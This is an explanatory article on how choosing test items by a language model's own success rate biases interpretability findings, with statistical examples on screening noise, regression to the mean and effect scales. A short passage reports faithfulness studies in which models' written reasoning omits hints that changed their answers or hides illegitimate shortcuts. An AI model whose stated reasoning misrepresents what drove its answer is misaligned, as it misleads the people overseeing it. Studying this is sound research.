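# How selecting tasks by a model's own success rate biases interpretability conclusions

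## How and why researchers select items by success rate

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers typically give a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, a set of test questions, or items. They observe or alter the model's internal activity as it answers, then draw a conclusion about how it recalls facts, does arithmetic or reasons. Many researchers keep only the benchmark items that the model answers correctly, or only those that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, because effects on such items are easier to measure. This selection leaves open whether a mechanism found on the chosen items also operates on items that the model always or never solves. Educational testers have chosen questions by expected success rate for decades, for related reasons.

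### Terms and methods

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at the usual settings it picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. One complete sampled response is called a rollout, and the written reasoning in it is called a trace. The success rate of an item is the probability that a given model, with a given prompt and sampling setting, answers it correctly. Researchers estimate it from repeated attempts. For example, a model that gets a geometry problem right in 7 out of 10 rollouts has an estimated success rate of 70% on that problem. Another model may score 0% or 100% on the same problem, so the success rate measures model-relative difficulty, which is how hard the item is for a particular model.

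Resampling applies the same idea to the middle of a trace. The researcher cuts the trace at some step, lets the model finish it many times and counts the final answers, then does the same one step later. The step's importance is how much the answers change. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition geometry problem. In two similar-looking steps of one trace, the model writes that something earlier may have gone wrong. The first step did not change the model's chance of reaching its correct final answer, but the second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

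Other methods examine the inside of the network. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour. In one much-studied task, the model should complete sentences such as "When Anna and Paul left the office, Paul gave the keys to" with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this circuit as its reference. That version has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some of these heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence towards the output, while others steer the copying away from the repeated name.

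Researchers commonly test such a proposal with activation patching. An activation is a value that a component computes while the model processes an input. Patching replaces it with its value from another input to see how the output changes. In the basic form described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, the researcher copies an internal state from a clean run into a corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. In the example, the corrupted sentence might have Anna hand over the keys, so that the model answers "Paul". If inserting one head's activation from the original run moves the output back towards "Anna", that head carries information the task depends on.

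*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) explains that circuit studies often measure a logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct token minus its score for a competitor. When only these two tokens are considered, the difference equals the log-odds of the correct one, log(p/(1−p)), where p is its share of their combined probability. This scale has no upper or lower limit, so a change remains visible even when p is already close to 100%.

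A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) trained one to classify what a sentence in a trace does, such as stating a plan, recalling a fact or carrying out a calculation. It reached a macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives every category equal weight) of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Other probes are trained to predict from the first tokens of a trace whether the answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but testing whether the model uses it requires patching or some other intervention.

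### Four selection rules

Early circuit studies rarely had to decide how to handle failures, because they used tasks that the model nearly always solved. In a test set of 26,000 prompts for the two-names task, Zhang and colleagues found only 225 errors by GPT-2 small, fewer than one in a hundred. On another early task, which asks for a plausible end year for a span of years, Michael Hanna and colleagues reported that the model's top choice was right every time. High accuracy suited the method, since a patch can restore a correct answer only if the clean run produced one. These studies measured success across many prompts from a few templates, whereas later work on reasoning measures it across repeated attempts at one problem. Later studies still tend to explain successes. Zhang and colleagues object to this because a circuit is an account of the model's behaviour, which includes its mistakes.

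When researchers began studying reasoning models, they encountered items that a model solves on some attempts but not others, and they adopted several rules for choosing among these items. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) reviews 18 papers on whether written reasoning reflects the computation behind an answer, and some related work, and records which items or traces each analysis counted. Pan and Pan chose the papers for comparison, so their review does not estimate how common any rule is.

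Correct-only filtering keeps the items or traces on which the model's answer is right. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used it when they looked for illegitimate shortcuts in answers to problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. The filter makes sense for that purpose because checking the final answer won't catch a bad argument that reaches the right one. Other researchers include both right and wrong answers, as Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues did when they averaged their measures over all reasoning samples.

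Some researchers use an intermediate band, keeping only items whose success rate falls within set limits. Bogdan and colleagues used 25 to 75% for their main analysis. Bulut (2026) also screened for intermediate difficulty in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, which studies whether traces contain "breakthrough" moments at which a solution suddenly comes within reach. Bulut ran two small open models on 89 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Bulut fixed the screening rules before measuring any breakthroughs, so the results could not influence which problems were selected.

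Outcome-balanced traces are a sample with fixed numbers of correct and incorrect traces, whatever their natural frequency. A researcher might take one of each for every problem. On a problem with a 70% success rate, failures then make up half the sample but only 30% of the traces the model generates, which affects any average over the sample. Researchers use the success-rate band to choose items and balancing to choose traces, so a study can do both, as *Thought Anchors* does.

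Studies of hints keep the items on which the hint changes the model's answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with and without a hint. In an example from the news summary *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hint cites a Stanford professor in support of a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues kept the pairs in which adding the hint switched the answer to the one it suggested, then checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned the hint. If the answer doesn't change, the hint has no visible influence that the trace could mention. This rule probably removes many items that the model answers the same way every time, even though it doesn't refer to success rates, because a firm answer should be harder to change. Martin Tutek and colleagues used a related criterion, keeping items on which the model gives the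 same answer with and without written reasoning, whether or not that answer is right.

### The design of *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues studied which sentences in a long reasoning trace determine the final answer. Their main model was R1-Distill Qwen-14B, an open DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They gave it 1,000 MATH problems, ten attempts each, and kept ten problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time, or three to seven times out of ten. Ten attempts give a rough estimate of the model's underlying success rate. They then generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each of the ten problems. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

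They then resampled these traces sentence by sentence. In a blog post of the same name, Bogdan and Macar explain that a trace is a single sample of everything the model might have written, and that only repeated sampling approximates the rest. The resulting measure, counterfactual importance, is computed in three steps.

1. For a sentence S, the model produces 100 rollouts from the point just before S, where it writes some replacement sentence T and continues to a final answer A′. It produces another 100 from the point just after S, which end in answers A.
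2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), compares the two distributions of final answers, with the sum running over all answers a. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
3. A filter removes rollouts in which T merely rewords S, because these give little information about what happens without S. Bogdan and colleagues compared the sentences with an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and counted two sentences as different when their cosine similarity was below 0.8, the median in their data.

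Written out, with ≉ for "differs in meaning from":

importance(S) = D[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110, so the right answer is 19. Expected accuracy declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes to calculate the decimal value first. As an invented example, if 30% of rollouts end in 19 and 70% in 20 without the sentence, and 80% end in 19 and 20% in 20 with it, the sentence's importance is 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58 with natural logarithms. If every rollout ended in 19 in both conditions, the importance would be zero.

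Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the sentences from all traces into eight categories. Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or reconsider an earlier step had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall facts or carry out calculations. Calculations were the largest category, at about a third of all sentences. They shift the answers most under an older measure, in which the researcher interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer. Bogdan and colleagues prefer their own measure because a calculation can be necessary for the answer and yet follow almost automatically from an earlier plan. In the base-16 trace, forced answers don't reveal the role of sentence 13 at all.

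The appendices add two experiments. The first found the same ranking of sentence types in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, over ten correct and ten incorrect traces. It used the same ten problems, which Bogdan and colleagues had screened with the Qwen model, so the 25 to 75% band describes Qwen's success rates and not necessarily Llama's. The second experiment used a wider band, 32 MATH problems with success rates of 10 to 90%, to test "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Switching off the 512 strongest receiver heads, over a quarter of the model's heads, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%. A control that switched off the same number of heads in each layer, with as little overlap with the receiver heads as possible, cut it to 37%. A later version of the paper adds MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. According to Pan and Pan, the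 step-importance analysis on MMLU uses only correct traces.

Bogdan and colleagues used only ten problems, all from one subject, and call the work preliminary. They also warn that counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacement sentences differ in meaning from the original.

### The case for selecting

A fixed outcome leaves no variation to explain. If a model solves a problem in every rollout, whatever it writes along the way, no single sentence can be shown to affect whether the answer is correct. If it never solves the problem, switching off a component cannot lower its accuracy. Bulut gives this reason for screening problems by difficulty, saying that measuring breakthroughs is informative only on problems the model sometimes solves. Bogdan and colleagues also applied this logic within traces, dropping all sentences after the point where more than 98%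 of resamples gave the same answer.

Developers who train reasoning models have a similar reason to select items with intermediate success rates. Reinforcement learning on mathematics typically rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, and these rewards vary most when the success rate is 50%. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses problems that a model now solves nearly every time. Its method is to start the model from part of one of its own incorrect traces, choosing the excerpt length that brings the success rate closest to 50%. Researchers can thus create intermediate items as well as search for them, although an item changed this way is not quite the original problem.

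Problems with mixed results also supply successes and failures under the same conditions. Without them, a researcher who compares correct with incorrect traces is largely comparing easy problems with hard ones. Bulut's analysis of public data suggests that this can be badly misleading. Probes that predict success are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance. On 192,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of problem difficulty that used nothing from the trace being scored reached 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the first few tokens of a trace. At the fourth token, it scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. Most of its apparent ability to predict success came from information about which problem was being attempted.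 Comparing attempts at the same problem requires both outcomes, which can be collected in a few attempts only when the success rate is in the middle of the range. At a 99% success rate, only about one attempt in a hundred fails, compared with one in two at 50%.

Selecting problems by success rate also saves compute. Twenty traces of 144 sentences, at 100 rollouts per sentence, require about 288,000 rollouts, compared with 10,000 for the screening. The same treatment for all 1,000 screened problems would require nearly 29 million, many of them on problems where the answer hardly changes. Du and colleagues used no success-rate band and took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school exercises to competition problems. They limited compute by using 50 rollouts per step and models of at most 8 billion parameters, mostly with extended reasoning switched off.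 Where they left it on, they excluded traces of more than 600 steps, keeping 81% of the responses. Excluding the longest traces is also a form of selection, and it may well disproportionately affect difficult problems.

### Selected items and the population

These reasons justify measuring on intermediate items, but they give no reason to expect other items to behave the same way. A finding can be true of the selected items and false of the population a reader has in mind. Suppose that a tenth of a benchmark's items have intermediate success rates, and that removing the planning sentences lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points on those items and changes nothing on the rest. The average effect over the benchmark is then 2 points. The selection gap, which is the value of a measure on the selected items minus its value on all items, is 18 points. Measuring every selected item perfectly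 would not reduce it. If planning sentences mattered equally on all items, the gap would be zero. Researchers who measure only the selected items cannot tell which case they are in.

Authors differ in how far they generalize beyond the items they selected. After the replication on the Llama model, Bogdan and colleagues suggest that their framework captures "fundamental properties of chain-of-thought reasoning". The replication does support a claim about more than one model, but it adds no new problems, so it provides little evidence about whether planning sentences matter as much on items outside the band. Bulut is more cautious. Exactly one of 178 combinations of problem and model met the criteria for a genuine breakthrough, and Bulut presents this as a count for a cohort chosen by difficulty, not as a rate for problems in general. For circuits, *From Approximation to Emergence* lists an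 explanation that covers only a narrow dataset among the main risks of patching, and calls for effects that carry over to held-out examples. Held-out prompts from the same template, with the same near-perfect success rate, would technically meet this requirement but would not show whether the explanation holds for prompts where the model succeeds less often.

Measuring the remaining items is not enough by itself either. If a planning sentence scores zero on a problem that the model always solves, the sentence may do nothing there. It may also do exactly what it does on harder problems, but score zero because any replacement the model would have written leads to the same answer.

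## Errors in estimating which items are intermediate

A study that accepts items with success rates of 25 to 75% has to estimate those rates from a limited number of attempts at each item. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), for example, scores each mathematics problem by the share of correct responses among five samples, so the score can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The score is right on average for an item chosen in advance, because overestimates and underestimates cancel over many repetitions, but these errors no longer cancel when researchers keep an item because of its score.

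### How items outside the band pass the screen

If attempts are independent, the number of successes K in n attempts follows the binomial distribution. An item with true success rate p then passes a screen that accepts between a and b successes with probability

P(a ≤ K ≤ b) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from a to b,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed.

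In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 items, the model's true success rate is 0.9 on 800 items, 0.5 on 100 and 0.05 on 100, so only 100 items belong in the intermediate band. Bogdan and colleagues kept items with three to seven successes in ten attempts. Under that rule, an item with a true rate of 0.5 passes 89% of the time, and an item with a true rate of 0.9 passes 7% of the time. Because the pool has 800 items with a true rate of 0.9, about 56 of them pass, and they make up more than a third of the items kept.

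| Attempts per item | Successes accepted | Kept, true rate 0.9 | Kept, true rate 0.5 | Kept, true rate 0.05 | Share of kept items outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1–3 | 275 | 88 | 19 | 77% |
| 10 | 3–7 | 56 | 89 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 25–75 | 0 | 100 | 0 | almost none |

The hundred-attempt screen is nearly perfect but takes 100,000 rollouts, ten times as many as the ten-attempt screen. Accepting only items with four to six successes out of ten needs no extra rollouts and reduces the share outside the band to about 14%, but it loses a quarter of the genuine intermediate items that the wider rule keeps. The narrower rule helps because most of the errors are at the edge of the wider range. Among items with exactly seven successes, about 80% have a true rate of 0.9, compared with about 5% of those with exactly five.

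A second run of the same ten-attempt screen would select a noticeably different set. About 83 of the 146 items kept the first time would pass again, including only four of the 56 with a true success rate of 0.9.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured this instability on real data in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, while testing a claim by Yulin Chen and colleagues that some hard problems are "unlearnable", meaning that a model improves very little on them in training even though it occasionally solves them. The model did improve on these problems, at about a third of the rate for learnable ones, but which problems counted as hard depended heavily on sampling. Chakma and colleagues used 1,023 MATH problems and a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and called a problem hard if its success rate was 10% or lower. They compared the sets of hard problems by Jaccard similarity, the number of items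 in both sets divided by the number in either. Sets from two evaluations of the same model, each with 32 rollouts per problem, had a similarity of 0.80. Sets from separate training runs had a similarity of 0.75, so resampling alone reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between runs. A different set of intermediate items after further training is therefore not enough to show that the model has changed.

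Chakma and colleagues also used the estimated spread of success rates to predict agreement at other budgets, getting 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem and 0.73 with 16. At 0.63, two sets of 100 items would share about 77. They projected that agreement of 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem, more than the 128 they measured. They had fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before collecting the data, and both results fell within the stated intervals. These figures apply to one model and a single cutoff at 10%, whereas an intermediate band has two cutoffs, and items can be misclassified at either. With 128 rollouts per problem in total, selecting difficult problems by a single count gave more repeatable sets (0.88) than splitting the rollouts into four counts of 32 and requiring a problem to qualify as difficult on all four (0.79).

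Labels such as "never solved" are just as uncertain. A model with a true success rate of 5% on an item will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time. Of 218 problems on which Chakma and colleagues saw no success in training, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts per problem. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, the small model Tmax-9B solved about 55% of one benchmark's tasks on a single attempt but 84% at least once in 32 attempts.

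A later success does not prove that the model has improved, either. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows 265 problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of them at least once in another 256 attempts. If training had not changed the model's success rate on a problem, and the two batches of attempts contained one success, that success would fall in the second batch half the time. If they contained five, all five would fall in the second batch about 3% of the time.

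### Regression to the mean

In the invented pool, the 56 high-rate items that pass the ten-attempt screen do so because the model had an unlucky run. Their success rate averages 68% in the screening and returns to 90% on fresh rollouts. This is regression to the mean. An unusual result is usually partly due to chance, and the chance part does not repeat. The average for the whole kept set rises from 57% to 65%. With the four-attempt screen it rises from 64% to 77%, which puts the average success rate above the top of the band. The average rises because most of the pool lies above the band, and it would fall in a pool of mostly very hard items.

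This biases the results when researchers reuse the screening rollouts as the baseline. Suppose they switch off a component of the network and sample again. If the component does nothing, accuracy on the kept items still appears to rise by 8 percentage points, from 57% to 65%. If switching it off lowers accuracy by 8 points, the component appears to be irrelevant. Researchers can remove this bias by sampling a fresh baseline, or by using one part of the original attempts for selection and another for measurement, but the items that wrongly passed the screen remain in the set.

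Researchers can reuse the screening traces to study how the model fails on an item, but not to estimate how often it fails. The screen selects items only by how many attempts succeeded, so for any one item it distorts the proportion of successful traces but not what the successful or failed traces look like.

The bias can be larger when researchers pick a single best result. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper bound on this bias in a study of harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and supplies its prompts and tools. If K candidates have measurement noise of scale s, the apparent winner's score exceeds its true mean by at most s√(2 ln K) on average. Single-run scores on the study's 48-task test had a standard deviation of 0.023, so the bound is 0.05 to 0.06 for 10 to 30 candidates with one run each. Averaging four runs per candidate halves the bound. The study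 also re-measured each accepted version before using it as the next baseline.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. Across all model-problem pairs with a difficulty rating, the passage lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. Excluding pairs where the model failed all ten attempts without the passage raised the measured loss to 17.1 points, and excluding those where it succeeded less than half the time raised it to 21.4. Much of the increase may be genuine, since a model that always fails a problem has no accuracy to lose. But Akimitsu used the same attempts to choose the pairs and to set the baseline, so lucky runs probably inflate the larger figures. Sampling at temperature zero should limit this by making answers more repeatable. Akimitsu based the headline estimate on the full sample.

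### The shape of the pool

The screen lets through many unsuitable items when the pool contains large numbers of items with true success rates just outside the band. If the 800 easy items in the invented pool had a true rate of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the pool would still be 80% easy, but the ten-attempt screen would let through an average of only about 0.1 of these 800 items, and about 1% of the kept items would lie outside the band.

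Chakma and colleagues' predictions of agreement between sets were off by 0.19 to 0.53 when they assumed that every problem had the same success rate, but by only 0.008 to 0.032 when they used the estimated spread of success rates. In their pool of 1,023 problems, the model failed all 128 attempts on 181 problems and solved another 111 at least once but in no more than about a tenth of attempts.

In *Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning*, Izermine, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a small maze-solving model 50 times on each of 300 boards. On 18 boards, the first attempt failed but at least one of the 50 succeeded. On the other 282, either the first attempt succeeded or all 50 failed. The 18 suit the researchers' purpose, which was to find boards where choosing among several attempts could rescue a failure, but they are not a count of intermediate boards. A board that the model solves half the time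 has an even chance of being excluded because the first attempt succeeds, and one that it solves 49 times out of 50 is included if the single failure comes first.

By contrast, *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests whether models can turn programming problems into formal specifications, reports mixed results on 41% of problems. Given three attempts at each of 581 problems, a model solved 202 every time, 142 never, and the other 237 once or twice. Three attempts per problem are too few to show how many of those 237 have true success rates near 50%.

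Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on batches of 128 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem, in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*. In ordinary training, about half of the problems in each batch had mixed results, meaning that some rollouts succeeded and others failed (66 problems for a 4-billion-parameter model and 61 for an 8-billion one). They had already removed problems that the smaller model solved at least 75% of the time, so these batches don't represent an unselected benchmark. In their software-engineering tasks, many of the mixed results were lopsided, such as one or seven successes out of eight.

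A broad intermediate category can include items that the model usually solves or usually fails. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorts problems into hard, medium and easy using eight rollouts, and counts a problem as medium if it has at least one success and at least one failure. A problem with a true success rate of 0.9 would be labeled medium 57% of the time and easy the other 43%. This mixing is likely to make differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

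### How the band moves

Even with perfect estimates, an item is intermediate only for a particular model in a particular setting. In *Verus-SpecGym*, at least one of three commercial models solved 486 problems, but all three solved only 214 of them. If researchers screen two models with the same rule, they generally study them on different items, so a difference in the findings may come from the items rather than the models. If they use the same items for both, the models' success rates differ, and the difference in the findings may come from that instead.

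The settings a model runs under can affect its success rate as much as the choice of model does. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the same Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model got three or fewer of eight attempts right on 17% of problems with reasoning and on 80% without it.

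Small wording changes have smaller effects. Akimitsu found that adding the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." raised average accuracy by about 6 percentage points, enough to move items near a limit across it. Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, affects some items more than others. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) tested 20 bug-fixing problems at several temperatures. As the temperature rose, success changed little on arithmetic tasks but fell sharply on graph-traversal and logical-reasoning tasks. With only three attempts per problem, some of the change in individual problems' success rates is probably noise.

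A token limit lowers the success rate by cutting off answers that the model has not finished. In Althoubi's tests, fewer than 1% of responses to MATH problems reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, but on AIME the share was as high as 11% for one reasoning model. The effect can be small. When Chakma and colleagues raised their limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, the set of difficult problems changed no more than when they repeated the evaluation at the same limit. The lower limit had cut off only about 10% of their model's answers. A limit of 1,024 would be far more restrictive for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

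### Different causes of a 50% success rate

Two items can have a true success rate of 50% for unrelated reasons. In one, the outcome may depend on a single uncertain decision, which is what researchers studying reasoning steps hope to find. The base-16 problem that Bogdan and colleagues used is probably an example, since the answer depends on whether the model notices that the leading digit is shorter in binary.

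In a multiple-choice item, the model may instead rule out two of four options and pick at random between the others. It will also be right half the time, but its trace may contain no step that explains its choice. Even an item on which the model guesses blindly among four options, with a true success rate of 25%, passes the three-to-seven screen 47% of the time. Althoubi estimates how common lucky guesses are by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. A model with accuracy a and chance rate c then knows a share (a−c)/(1−c) of the answers. After excluding responses that matched no option, Althoubi found that Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, scored 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Under this assumption, it knew 18% of the answers, and 53% of its correct responses were lucky guesses.

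Grading errors can make an item's success rate look intermediate even when the model isn't uncertain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that treated the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, so a model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong could lose the point. The paper traces a false difference of 29.8 percentage points to this fault. If a model adds such an explanation in half its responses, an item it always answers correctly can appear to have a 50% success rate. Better graders make this less likely. In Akimitsu's experiment, two independent AI judges agreed on 97.6% of a sample of responses.

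The wrong answers offer a clue to the cause. Althoubi's collision index is the probability that two wrong responses to the same problem, drawn at random, give the same answer:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ−1) / n(n−1),

where n is the number of wrong responses and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If a model fails five times and answers 20 each time, the index is 1, which fits a single decision that went wrong. If it gives five different answers, the index is 0, and the errors more likely have several sources. The index is less informative for multiple-choice items, because blind guesses spread evenly over three wrong options coincide a third of the time. Shuffling the options between attempts can help there, since a choice that depends on an option's position will then change. In an experiment by Kaihua Ding that Althoubi cites, shuffling lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50%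 to 29%.

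## Why measured importance peaks at intermediate success rates

Even with a perfect screen, the measured effect of a reasoning step or network component would depend on the model's success rate on the selected items. A step or component that helps the model equally on every item will change the success rate most where that rate is near 50%. Researchers can therefore measure a large effect on items of intermediate difficulty and a small one on easy items even when the mechanism is the same.

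### One shift, many effect sizes

Suppose the success rate p is a logistic function of an internal score z, p = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ). The slope of this curve is p(1−p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.0475 when p = 0.95. A small change in the score therefore moves the success rate about five times as much on a 50% item as on a 95% item. The table shows the effect of a step that raises the score by 1.

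| Success rate without the step | Success rate with it | Rise (percentage points) | KL divergence (nats) | p(1−p)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 22.5 | 0.107 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 14.1 | 0.078 | 0.094 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 3.1 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The fourth column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats, the unit when the logarithm is natural. Bogdan and colleagues use this divergence to measure importance, and this simplified version treats every answer as either right or wrong. It is nearly seven times as large on the 50% item as on the 95% item. For a small logit shift d, the divergence is approximately p(1−p)d²/2, and the last column gives this value for d = 1. The approximation is rough for a shift this large, but it has the same peak.

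A band of 25 to 75% selects the items on which a given shift in logits changes the success rate most. People use the band for this reason, but it also causes the bias. In the invented pool from the previous section, 800 items have a true success rate of 90%, 100 have 50% and 100 have 5%. The step would raise the success rate by 23 points on the intermediate items and by about 8 points on average over the pool. The selection gap is 15 points in success rate but zero in logits, because the step shifts every item by the same amount in logits.

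Researchers who patch activations know this problem from single-token predictions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a component that adds 2 to the logit of the right answer may raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer the logit difference because the layers of a language model add their outputs together, so a component can easily contribute a fixed amount to a logit but not to a probability. They concede that this does not hold everywhere, since some components may adjust their output to what earlier ones have contributed.

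The choice of scale can also change which part of a prompt seems to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL that patched five layers at a time. A ratio expressing the weight of the subject's last token was 4.33 when the researchers measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference.

### How far a trace can move the success rate

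The logistic curve is harder to justify for whole rollouts, because their success depends on thousands of token choices and no single score inside the network has to determine it. But for one measure of step importance, a peak at a 50% success rate follows from probability theory alone.

That measure is advantage, which Du and colleagues borrow from reinforcement learning. For a step a that follows the text s,

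A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the probability that a rollout from s succeeds, and Q(s,a) is the same probability once the model has also written a. Unlike the KL divergence, advantage is positive for steps that help and negative for steps that hurt, and it ignores shifts from one wrong answer to another.

Suppose success means a correct answer. V(s) already averages over everything the model might write next, so the next step changes it by zero on average. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove this for any fixed way of continuing a trace. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same property to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. They show that if such a probability starts at p and ends at 0 or 1, its squared changes add up to p(1−p) on average. In their example,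 someone watches two coin tosses and tracks the chance of two heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0 and the squared change is 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then moves to 0 or 100%, so the squared changes total 5/16. The average is 3/16, or 0.25 × 0.75.

The squared advantages of all the steps in a trace therefore add up, on average, to 0.25 on an item the model solves 50% of the time, 0.0475 on one it solves 95% of the time, and 0 on one it always solves. How the model reasons affects only how this total is divided among the steps, so a larger total on intermediate items isn't evidence that the model reasons differently on them. This result applies to exact probabilities and to traces at their natural frequency, not to outcome-balanced traces.

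On easy items, the rare failures account for most of the average squared change in the probability of success. If the model solves an item 95% of the time and a single step settles the outcome, the probability rises by 0.05 at that step in a successful trace and falls by 0.95 in a failed one. Failed traces are 5% of all traces, but they account for 95% of the average squared change.

The peak moves when success is defined as something other than reaching the correct answer. In most of their analyses, Du and colleagues use self-advantage, the change in the probability of reaching the answer the trace actually reached, right or wrong. This probability ends at 1, so it must rise a lot when that answer was unlikely at the start. A model that gives a different wrong answer on every attempt has a success rate of zero but large self-advantages. Self-advantage should therefore be highest on items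 where the model's answers vary, including many that it never solves.

### How rare consequential steps are

Du and colleagues collected ten responses to each of their 180 problems from three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) with extended reasoning turned off. They also ran the smallest model with extended reasoning turned on, using three of the six benchmarks. They call a step consequential if it changes the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1.

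Fifty rollouts per step are too few to detect such changes one step at a time. A comparison of 50 rollouts before a step with 50 after it reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more when the probability is near 50%. Sampling noise also peaks at 50%. If the true probability stayed there for 100 steps, noise alone would produce squared changes adding up to about 1.0, four times the total that a real trace can average. Du and colleagues therefore use a changepoint test, which combines neighbouring steps:

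1. An algorithm divides the trace into stretches within which the probability looks constant. A stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 rollouts.
2. At each boundary between stretches, they keep the jump only if it exceeds 0.1 with a probability of at least 95%.
3. They discard the boundary unless the data place it at a single step.

These rules kept 7,563 of 17,310 candidate boundaries, with a median jump of about 0.31. To check the results, Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half and repeated the selection. Between 97% and 99% of the steps selected on one half passed again on the other, compared with 10% to 36% when they tested every step separately. The main weakness is gradual change. When they simulated a steady rise over five steps, the test wrongly attributed the rise to a single step in 81% of cases. They estimate that few real traces contain such rises, though more do when extended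 reasoning is on.

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model without extended reasoning, 1.8% of steps were consequential in a test set drawn from five of the benchmarks. With extended reasoning, the share was about 0.5%. Harder datasets had more consequential steps. Almost every response to an AIME problem contained at least one, but fewer responses to MATH500 and the grade-school problems of GSM8K did.

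Du and colleagues expected this trend because they considered written reasoning largely superfluous on easy problems, which may be true. The measure would produce much of the trend regardless. When a model nearly always gives the same answer, the probability of that answer starts close to 1, and from above 0.9 it cannot rise by more than the threshold of 0.1, however much a step helps. A step needs to add 0.4 logits to count as consequential when the probability starts at 0.5, but 1.2 logits when it starts at 0.85.

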